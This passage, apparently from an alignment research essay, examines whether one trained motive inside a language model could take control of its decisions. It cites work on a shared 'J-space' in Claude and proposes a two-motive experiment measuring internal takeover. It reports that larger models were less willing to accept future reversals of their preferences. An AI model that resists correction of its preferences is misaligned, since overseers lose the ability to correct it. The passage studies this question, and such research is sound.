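A part that takes over by steering attention needs a channel that affects many of the system's decisions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers looked for the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to use that word, immediately or later. They call the space formed by small combinations of these patterns the J-space.

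Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes tests of whether the model uses these patterns. The researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and found the pattern for "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Several processes must therefore read the same information, so a part that controlled that information could influence all of them.

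The J-space holds only a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed its contents, multi-step reasoning almost completely failed, but Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. Claude named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language, but it continued the passage in Spanish. A part that controlled the J-space could therefore influence deliberate reasoning without controlling everything the model does.

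A shared channel is not evidence of rival motives. "Spider" and "France" are pieces of information without aims. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports some competition for access to the J-space, but information can compete for limited room without belonging to different parts. The researchers also found no obviously separate input processors like those that global workspace theory attributes to the brain. Their method identifies the channel only approximately, partly because it looks for concepts that correspond to single vocabulary items.

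Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple programs called *linear probes* to predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted preferences almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the model's choices. So the activity contains information about what the whole model tends to prefer, but the probes' success doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose, or that the information comes from separate motives.

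### What measurements of the whole model leave out

If a model with two motives becomes perfectly consistent, a utility function will fit its choices well whether the motives compromised or one eliminated the other. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to identify each motive and measure its influence separately.

Comparing models of different sizes doesn't solve this problem, because a large model isn't a later stage of a small one. Greater consistency in the large model therefore doesn't show that any part gained control over time. Training could have made all its motives more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were less willing to accept future reversals of their preferences. That unwillingness might protect whatever mixture of motives the models already have, but the researchers did not find that current models actively resist such changes.

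The tests also usually start fresh with each question, so a part could not carry a gain forward. Even a thousand separate questions therefore can't show whether small gains would accumulate over many connected tasks.

### An experiment with two motives

The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative. Researchers would train a research assistant to have two motives. One always prefers more experiments and values each additional one equally. The other concerns presentation and has the same cyclic preferences among tables, charts and prose as before. The researchers would give both motives the same amount of training and adjust them until they had equal influence at the start.

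1. The researchers first check that the motives are separate. They look for internal components that they can switch off to weaken one motive while leaving the other almost unchanged. If they find none, the model may have learned a single blended policy, and the experiment can't test a takeover.
2. The assistant then works on 200 research tasks. In each, it divides 100 steps between running experiments and improving the report. One copy can leave notes for its next task, while another starts every task without notes. The weights stay fixed in both.
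3. At the start and end of selected tasks, the researchers make temporary copies of the assistant and give them 100 test decisions. They switch off each motive in turn and count how many decisions change. If switching off the experiment motive changes 30 decisions and switching off the presentation motive changes 20, the experiment motive has a 60% share of the influence.

The third step is necessary because the number of steps a motive uses doesn't measure how much it controls. For example, a motive about presentation that kept changing tables to prose and back would use many steps, even if it had little effect on anything else.

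The results might show one of these patterns in the experiment motive's share:

| Pattern | Start of task 1 | End of task 1 | Start of task 200 without notes | Start of task 200 with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gains disappear between tasks | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Gains level off | 50% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Gains keep accumulating | 50% | 60% | 50% | 95% |

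Only the last pattern would look like a takeover. The copy without notes should return to 50% at the start of every task, because neither its weights nor its memory has changed. If it didn't, the measurement would be faulty. Deleting the other copy's notes after task 200 would show whether its lead depended on them.

The experiment motive might still gain influence for reasons unrelated to consistency. For example, experimental results may be easier to record in notes than formatting preferences. The researchers should therefore train a second version in which the presentation motive is consistent and the experiment motive has cyclic preferences among three kinds of experiment. In a third version, both motives would be consistent. If the experiment motive gained influence in all three versions, its subject matter would explain this better than its coherence.

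Luck could also give one motive an early lead. To check for this, the researchers could train 20 assistants separately, ten with each of the first two versions, and count in how many the consistent motive was ahead after task 200. If coherence made no difference and each motive were equally likely to lead, the consistent one would be ahead in 15 or more assistants only about 2% of the time.

The researchers would also need to examine how the experiment motive gained any lead. It might have exploited the presentation motive's cyclic preferences, controlled the order of choices or simply produced more useful notes. They could repeat the tasks with the presentation motive's preferences made consistent and its initial influence unchanged. If the experiment motive then stopped gaining influence, that would be good evidence that it had been exploiting the other's incoherence.

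Even then, the experiment would show only that a takeover can happen between motives that researchers trained into a model. Motives that form during ordinary training may be harder to separate, less able to plan or more equally consistent. To apply the result to an existing model, researchers would have to find such motives in it and repeat the measurements on them.
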